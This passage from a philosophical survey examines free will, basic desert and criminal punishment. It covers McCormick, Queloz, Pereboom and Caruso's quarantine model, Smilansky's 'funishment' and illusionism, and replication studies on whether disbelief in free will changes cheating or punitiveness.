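McCormick agrees with Nichols that practical interests bear on how we use "free will", but she thinks one set of interests should prevail. She starts with the example of Anne, who heals people with traditional remedies in a village that burns witches. Anne's friend says there are no witches, meaning nobody has made a pact with the devil. A scholar who wants to learn about the remedies uses "witch" to mean healers like her, so he says witches exist and Anne is one. On a view like Nichols's, both statements can be true, but the scholar's could get Anne killed. Saving her matters more than his research, and he loses nothing by calling her a healer, so he should use "witch" as her friend does.

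Eliminativists about free will have a similar concern. Blame and punishment do a lot of harm, and if nobody has the control that would make people deserve it, the harm is undeserved. McCormick takes this seriously, but she thinks that refusing to say wrongdoers acted freely also does harm. Wronging someone implies that they do not matter, and that implication goes unchallenged if nobody holds the wrongdoer responsible.

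In McCormick's example, an autocrat named Vlad invades a neighbouring country and orders attacks on schools and maternity wards. After his capture, Yulia testifies before an international tribunal. Her only child died in an airstrike, and soldiers acting on Vlad's orders assaulted her. She says he freely ordered these things and is to blame. His lawyers reply that his genes and brutal upbringing made him what he is, so he is not free in the sense that would justify punishing him. Nichols would have to say that both Yulia and the lawyers may be speaking truly, but the tribunal cannot find Vlad both guilty and innocent. McCormick thinks it should side with Yulia even if Vlad does not deserve punishment in the basic sense, and she asks what eliminativists would say to Yulia if he went unpunished.

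Pereboom could support a public finding that Vlad knowingly ordered these crimes and wronged Yulia, compensation for what she suffered, and Vlad's confinement for as long as he remained dangerous. McCormick acknowledges that leading eliminativists care about victims and propose alternatives to retributive punishment. But Pereboom would not tell Yulia that Vlad deserves to suffer even if it does no good, and some victims will feel let down by this.

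The choice of a definition cannot close that gap. If the tribunal uses "free" so that Yulia's statement is true, Vlad's lawyers can drop the word and still argue that it is unjust to make him suffer for what his genes and upbringing led him to do. McCormick answers that justice to victims matters more than the risk of undeserved harm to wrongdoers. That is a moral judgement about how to treat Vlad, and people could accept or reject it whether or not they call his actions free. Her argument gives a better reason for keeping the word "free" than for punishing Vlad. If victims would take "he did not act freely" to mean that what happened to them was nobody's fault, people should hesitate to say it in front of them.

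### Judging concepts by what people need

Queloz (2025), in *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, offers a more general way to choose. The concepts people use determine what they treat as a reason for what. Someone with the concept of a voluntary action, for instance, will treat the fact that an action was involuntary as a reason not to blame the person who did it. Queloz thinks we should also ask for reasons to use one concept rather than another, and that the needs a concept serves can provide them.

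He argues that we need a concept of the voluntary so that we can hold people accountable for some of what they do while respecting fairness and freedom. A concern for fairness can lead people to deepen the concept until an action counts as voluntary only if it doesn't depend on luck or anything else outside the agent's control. But every human action depends partly on such things, so no action is voluntary in this sense. The deepened concept therefore doesn't distinguish an adviser who lied for a bonus from one who lied because a gangster was threatening his children. This is unfair to the second adviser, so the concept fails to meet the concern for fairness that led people to adopt it.

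Queloz therefore recommends a concept of the voluntary that he calls superficial. On this concept, an action is less voluntary the more it results from forces outside the agent's will. The adviser who wanted a bonus acted much more voluntarily than the one who was protecting his children, even if both choices had causes that predated the advisers' births.

Queloz thinks the problem of free will is two problems, and that a superficial concept of the voluntary avoids only the first. The first is how to reconcile our descriptions of human psychology with our descriptions of the physical world. The second is how to reconcile our psychology with morality. On the second, Queloz follows Bernard Williams, who thought that many moral ideas, including common ideas of obligation and blame, presuppose a will unaffected by luck. If people adopt a superficial concept of the voluntary but keep those ideas,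 they may conclude that nobody is ever really to blame. So they would have to change their ideas about blame as well.

A hard incompatibilist can accept much of this. Pereboom also needs to distinguish the greedy adviser from the frightened one, because they call for different responses, and a superficial concept would help him do so. But the need for this distinction does not show that the greedy adviser deserves to suffer. Queloz says that people deserve to be held accountable to the extent that they act voluntarily, and Pereboom will ask whether this desert is basic.

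The demanding concept may also have a use that Queloz underrates. He grants that some concepts may be worth having even if nothing falls under them, but he thinks the concept of the voluntary is not one of them, because its purpose is to mark differences among real actions. Yet Anne's friend needs the idea of a pact with the devil to say that nobody has made one. Skeptics similarly need a way to describe the control that they think retribution requires and nobody has. People could use both concepts if they gave them different names.

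Queloz expects people with different concerns to need different concepts to some extent, and thinks they can disagree more respectfully if they see this. Someone who campaigns against harsh sentences may have good reason to reserve "free will" for the kind of control that would justify such sentences. Someone who works with victims of crime may have equally good reason to use it for the ordinary control the offenders had. Neither need be mistaken about what people can do. But if they testify at the same trial, they will have to explain what they mean by the term, or the jury may think they disagree about the facts.

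## What would change if basic desert were given up

Whether anyone basically deserves to suffer can change a criminal sentence by many years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American Law Institute has revised its Model Penal Code to make desert the main principle of sentencing, and the US Supreme Court has treated retribution as the "primary justification for the death penalty". If skeptics about basic desert are right, courts need another reason for every sentence and should shorten or drop those for which they can't find one. Dennett thinks the good effects of punishment justify it. Pereboom and Caruso want to replace punishment with something closer to quarantine.

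### The quarantine model

Their argument starts from infectious disease:

1. Many carriers of dangerous diseases are not responsible, in any sense, for having caught them.
2. A state may still quarantine them, because people have a right to protect themselves and others from harm.
3. If skeptics are right, dangerous criminals are not responsible for their crimes in the basic desert sense.
4. A state may still detain them, for the same reason that it may quarantine carriers.

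The second step appeals to a right of self-defence, not to the greatest overall good. Suppose a man who has been drugged without his knowledge attacks you. You may push him away, and injure him if you must. Once he has collapsed, you may not break his arm, even if that would frighten off other attackers. Pereboom and Caruso think the same limit applies to the state, which may not treat an offender more harshly than it must to protect people from him. Caruso calls this the principle of least infringement. Just as a mild infection does not justify quarantine, a minor crime may justify no more than monitoring.

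The comparison with quarantine also implies that the state has duties to the people it detains. Just as doctors should try to cure patients in quarantine, the state should try to rehabilitate offenders. If it can't rehabilitate someone and has to confine him for life, it may not make his life more miserable than safety requires.

Caruso develops the analogy into a "public health-quarantine model" in *Free Will Skepticism and Criminal Behavior* (2016). Public health officials are supposed to prevent epidemics as well as contain them, and he thinks the state has a similar duty to deal with the causes of crime, including social injustice. Better schools and mental health care would be part of this. A government that neglected them and relied on detention would be like one that let sewage into the water supply and then quarantined the sick.

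### A liar and a harmless murderer

On this model, the regulator may stop the adviser who lied to his client from selling investments, or have someone check his recommendations. If either measure protects his clients, the state may not imprison him. He must still repay the client, because Caruso and Pereboom do not base compensation on desert.

A deterrence theorist would set the penalty by its effect on other advisers. If a lie earns a bonus of £10,000 and the regulator catches one liar in ten, the fine must be more than £100,000 for lying to lose money on average. A retributivist would object that this is far more than the lie deserves. Pereboom would object that it penalises one man for the nine who were not caught. All three would do something about the adviser, and they disagree mainly about how much.

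These views disagree more sharply about a murderer who is no longer dangerous. Suppose a man killed his business partner, and an illness has since left him too weak to hurt anyone. Courts face similar cases when they try people in their nineties for wartime atrocities. A retributivist can say that he still deserves years in prison. A deterrence theorist would imprison him only if letting him go might encourage others to kill, and in principle would be satisfied if the public only believed that he was in prison. On the quarantine model, the state has no right to detain him, though it may publicly establish what he did and make him compensate the victim's family.

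The outcome of the dispute about basic desert can therefore determine whether this man goes to prison. It matters less for most violent offenders, because they may well still be dangerous when a court sentences them.

### Detaining people who have done nothing

Disease carriers in quarantine have usually harmed no one, so the quarantine analogy seems to allow the state to detain dangerous people who have committed no crime. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry says that Pereboom and Caruso's model protects the innocent because they pose no direct threat. That is a good answer to the worry that a state might frame a harmless person to deter others, but it does not help an innocent person who is likely to kill.

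A better reply is that nobody can identify such people reliably. Suppose one person in a thousand will commit a serious violent crime, and a test detects 90 percent of them but wrongly picks out 5 percent of everyone else. In a city of a million people, the test would pick out 900 future criminals and 49,950 harmless people. Fewer than two in a hundred of those detained would have hurt anyone. The principle of least infringement also favours milder measures. If an adviser has never lied but would do so for a large enough bonus, his firm can stop paying large bonuses.

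This reply depends on the tests being inaccurate. If a perfect test existed and nothing milder would work, a skeptic would have to accept detention, as most people already do for someone whose severe mental illness makes him an immediate danger to others. Retributivists can say that punishment, at least, is justified only after a crime.

The philosopher Christopher New suggested that if officials could be confident that someone would commit a crime, it might be right to punish him in advance, and that the usual objection is just a bias about time. A libertarian can answer that the person may still change his mind. Smilansky thinks a compatibilist cannot give that answer, because in a deterministic world the crime is already settled. But compatibilists can say that people deserve blame only for what they have done, however certain their future crimes are, and that seems a good reason not to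 punish them in advance.

### Sentences out of proportion

Retributivists limit punishment to what the crime deserves. Without desert, a thief who will certainly steal again might be detained longer than a murderer who will certainly not kill again. Pereboom and Caruso can reply that restrictions must be proportionate to the danger, and that the risk of petty theft does not justify years of confinement. This protects the thief, but the length of detention would still depend on the danger a person poses rather than on the crime. If two men commit a murder together and only one remains dangerous, he may be detained for life while the other goes free.

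Skeptics accept this difference, and they can point out that retributivists have the opposite problem. A man who has served the sentence he deserves may still be planning to kill his former wife, and a pure retributivist has no reason to keep him in prison. Many legal systems avoid both problems by considering both desert and public safety.

The objection that detention might never end is harder to answer. Quarantine for an infection usually lasts for a known incubation period, or until a test comes back negative. No test can show that a violent man has become safe, and officials who release him by mistake will attract more criticism than officials who keep a harmless man too long. A fixed sentence protects prisoners from this caution. Skeptics could set maximum terms and require the state to prove regularly that each detainee is still dangerous. They would set the maximum because officials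 make mistakes, so it would not be a measure of what the crime deserved.

### Compensation and deterrence

People in quarantine give up their freedom for the sake of others, and it seems fair to compensate them. Smilansky (2011), in *Hard Determinism and Punishment*, argues that people who deny desert owe offenders something similar, which he calls "funishment". A post with the same title on the blog Marginal Revolution summarises his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

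1. It is wrong to punish people for what is not their fault.
2. Locking people up is a form of punishment, even if the only aim is safety.
3. So if the state has to lock up offenders who don't deserve it, it must compensate them.
4. Compensation would make detention so much less unpleasant that crime would probably increase a great deal.
5. That increase would be unjust too.

Smilansky calls this a practical reductio of hard determinism, meaning that nobody could put the view into practice, whether or not it is true. The argument applies equally to hard incompatibilism, because it assumes only that offenders do not deserve their detention.

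If the state fully compensates offenders for being detained, they are as well off in detention as outside it, so the threat of detention gives them no reason to obey the law. The state can keep some deterrence only by compensating them less, but then detainees suffer a loss that, according to skeptics, they do not deserve.

Ferzan (2011), in *Does Hard Determinism Require “Funishment” Instead of Punishment?*, identifies three points where a reader might resist Smilansky's argument: why citizens owe offenders so much, why crime would become attractive, and whether a practical reductio proves anything. She thinks Smilansky defends all three, but skeptics have a response to each.

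Skeptics can deny that citizens owe detained offenders full compensation. If people may defend themselves against an attacker who is not to blame, it is not obvious that they must then make him as well off as before. Crime victims also have a claim on the state's limited money. But skeptics themselves chose to compare offenders to carriers of disease, and many people think a government should at least replace the wages of someone it orders to stay at home. The more closely offenders resemble carriers, the harder it is to refuse them similar compensation.

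Skeptics can also doubt that crime would become attractive. Most people would not give up their families, friends and work for comfortable confinement. Someone who is homeless might, but Caruso would presumably answer that the state should have housed him in the first place. Yet if detention still deters most people because it deprives them of things that no comfort can replace, then detainees are not fully compensated, and Smilansky will say that they suffer an injustice.

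If the practical reductio succeeded, it would show only that a society may have to treat some people unjustly to protect others, which Smilansky thinks is true, and not that anyone deserves to suffer. Pereboom would find it awkward to agree, because making detention less comfortable than justice requires in order to deter others would use detainees in the way he criticises deterrence theorists for allowing. He does better to insist that the state owes detainees only decent conditions and real help with rehabilitation. Smilansky has complained that Pereboom's reply to the argument overlooks the loss of deterrence, but that loss may be modest if the state owes no more than this.

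### Smilansky's dualism

Smilansky thinks people lack libertarian free will, so his defense of retribution does not rest on it. He thinks compatibilists and hard determinists are each right about part of the problem.

Compatibilists are right that control matters, and that it would be unfair to treat an adviser who lies for a bonus the same as one who lies to protect his children from a gangster. The first adviser could have avoided punishment by acting on reasons he understood, and in that sense he is responsible. Smilansky thinks a decent society must respect such distinctions.

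Hard determinists are right that this responsibility is shallow, because the first adviser's greed has causes he had no part in. So even when he gets the punishment compatibilists consider fair, he is in a way a victim of circumstances. Smilansky holds that the punishment is just at one level and unjust at a deeper one, and that both judgements stand.

This describes many people's mixed feelings about a criminal with a terrible childhood, but it is less helpful to a judge who has to sentence the harmless murderer. Smilansky would keep compatibilist practices, partly because he thinks they are safer, and wants us to acknowledge the tragedy of punishing people who lack libertarian free will. Pereboom can reply that if prison would be deeply unjust to this man and nobody's safety depends on it, the judge should let him go as well as acknowledge the tragedy.

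### Leaving the illusion in place

Smilansky thinks it would be dangerous for most people to look at responsibility from the deeper level. They might excuse their own wrongdoing as something they could not ultimately help, or stop taking pride in what they had worked for. He expects "acute psychological discomfort" and a threat to morality. So he recommends illusionism, the view that people should be left with their false belief in free will and that those who have seen through it should keep the truth to themselves. More recently, he has called acting on the denial of free will and desert a dangerous gamble and morally irresponsible.

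Thomas Nadelhoffer defends the opposite policy, disillusionism. He thinks false beliefs about responsibility encourage hatred, revenge and intolerance, and that philosophers and psychologists should help correct these beliefs. Skeptics can add that keeping the present system of punishment is risky too, because if they are right, it makes large numbers of prisoners suffer for no good reason.

Smilansky also assumes that most people have "distinct and strong beliefs" that responsibility requires libertarian free will, but the surveys do not support this. Most participants blamed Jeremy for robbing the bank in a deterministic world, so they may have less of an illusion to lose than Smilansky supposes. Illusionism also requires an uncomfortable secrecy. A judge who accepted it would sentence a man to thirty years while believing that the sentence was in one respect deeply unjust, and would think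 it best that the man never found out why.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry compares the fear of disbelief in free will with an older fear that morality would collapse if people stopped believing in God. Many societies have become more secular without the predicted rise in antisocial behaviour. The comparison is encouraging, but disbelief in free will might seem to give people an excuse for what they do, which disbelief in God does not.

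### Does disbelief make people cheat?

Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler published two experiments in 2008 that seemed to confirm Smilansky's fears. *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues, 2020) describes them in detail. In the first, 30 people read one of two passages by the biologist Francis Crick, either an attack on free will or a discussion of consciousness that did not mention it. They then did 20 mental arithmetic problems on a computer for money. The researchers told them that, because of a fault, the answer to each problem would appear unless they pressed the space bar, and that nobody would know whether they had pressed it. Those who had read the attack on free will cheated more often.

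In the second experiment, with 122 people in five groups, some participants spent a minute on each of 15 statements supporting determinism. They then answered 15 test questions for a dollar per correct answer, and could overpay themselves without getting caught. They took more money than the other groups.

Other researchers have struggled to repeat these results. The Open Science Collaboration, which tried to replicate 100 psychology experiments, reported a failure in 2015. Its text might have been too hard to understand, or its measure of belief too crude, so *Many Labs 5* tested 621 people, some with the earlier materials and some with improved ones. The improvements made no difference. Neither belief in free will nor cheating changed noticeably, and people with weaker beliefs in free will were no more likely to cheat. Nadelhoffer, Shepard and their colleagues also largely failed to repeat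 the results in five more studies, which had between 162 and 982 participants.

*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. The table gives each effect size in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| | Sample | Change in belief in free will | Change in cheating |
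|---|---|---|---|
| Vohs and Schooler, first experiment | 30 people | 1.20 | 0.88 |
| Vohs and Schooler, second experiment | 122 people | 1.46 | 0.84 |
| *Many Labs 5* | 621 people | 0.06 (no clear effect) | 0.08 (no clear effect) |
| Genschow and colleagues | 119 experiments on belief, 8 on cheating | 0.29 | 0.39 (no clear effect); zero after correction |

Small experiments produce a clear result only if the effect looks large, and journals prefer clear results, so effects tend to be overstated in published small experiments. The correction adjusts for this. Genschow and colleagues found the same pattern in 23 experiments on antisocial behaviour more generally. The average effect was 0.33, but the larger experiments tended to show no effect, and the average effect disappeared after correction.

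There is little evidence that arguments against free will make people behave worse. Genschow and colleagues caution that this does not prove the arguments are harmless. The texts used in the experiments weakened belief in free will only slightly, and the change had begun to fade by the end of the session. Living for decades among people who deny free will might have effects that reading one text does not.

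These experiments also did not test what Pereboom recommends. Reading texts against free will made people more fatalistic, and reduced their belief that the mind is separate from the body about as much as their belief in free will. Pereboom wants people to give up basic desert while continuing to deliberate and to call one another to account, and nobody has shown what happens to people who are persuaded to do this.

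### Does disbelief make people less punitive?

Skeptics hope that disbelief in free will makes people less retributive. Shariff, Greene and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Free Will and Punishment* with a case much like that of the harmless murderer. They asked 46 students to imagine being jurors sentencing a man who had beaten someone to death. He would first have two years of treatment that was almost certain to work. The prosecution and the defence agreed that he would not offend again, and that keeping him in prison after the treatment would not deter anyone else. Students who had read Crick's attack on free will recommended about five more years in prison on average, compared with about ten among those who had read a neutral passage.

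In another experiment with 88 students, Shariff and colleagues used popular science articles about the brain that never mentioned free will. Students who read them recommended shorter sentences than students who read about other science, and rated the killer's blameworthiness at 5.5 instead of 6.0 on a seven-point scale.

These effects have not proved reliable either. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016), in *Not the free will worth looking for*, found no effect on blame or punishment. Genschow and colleagues combined nine experiments on punishment and found an average reduction of 0.15, which was small enough to be due to chance and disappeared after correction. They also mention a study in which reading a text against free will changed professional judges' beliefs but not their judgements. Even if Shariff and colleagues' original result were reliable, it would give skeptics only limited comfort,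 because the students who had just read Crick still wanted to imprison a harmless man for about five years. Under the quarantine model, he should go free after his treatment.

Surveys show a more consistent link between belief in free will and support for punishment. Shariff and colleagues questioned 244 Americans and found that those who believed more strongly in free will gave more support to retribution, but no more to punishment for the sake of its effects. In *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries*, Walton, Kirkland and Bastian (2026) asked 8,917 people how much someone deserved punishment for minor wrongs, such as keeping too much change, or denting a parked car and driving away. Within countries, people who believed more strongly in free will were slightly more punitive. An increase of one standard deviation in belief went with an increase of 0.11 in punitiveness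 on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.18 for the importance of religion. Support for the death penalty was not clearly higher in countries with stronger average belief in free will.

A survey like this cannot show that belief in free will makes people punitive. People who want to punish may find it convenient to believe that wrongdoers are free, or a strict upbringing may encourage both attitudes. Walton and colleagues cite experiments that bear on causes. In one, people who learned about an office bully's difficult past saw him as having less control over the kind of person he became, and were then less punitive towards him. In others, weakening belief in free will made people more forgiving and less hateful, without necessarily making them hold anyone less accountable. Pereboom hopes for this combination, but after the failed replications it would be wise to wait for larger studies.

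Like the earlier surveys, this one does not isolate basic desert. To do that, researchers would have to ask whether the driver who dented the car should suffer even if the suffering would do nobody any good.
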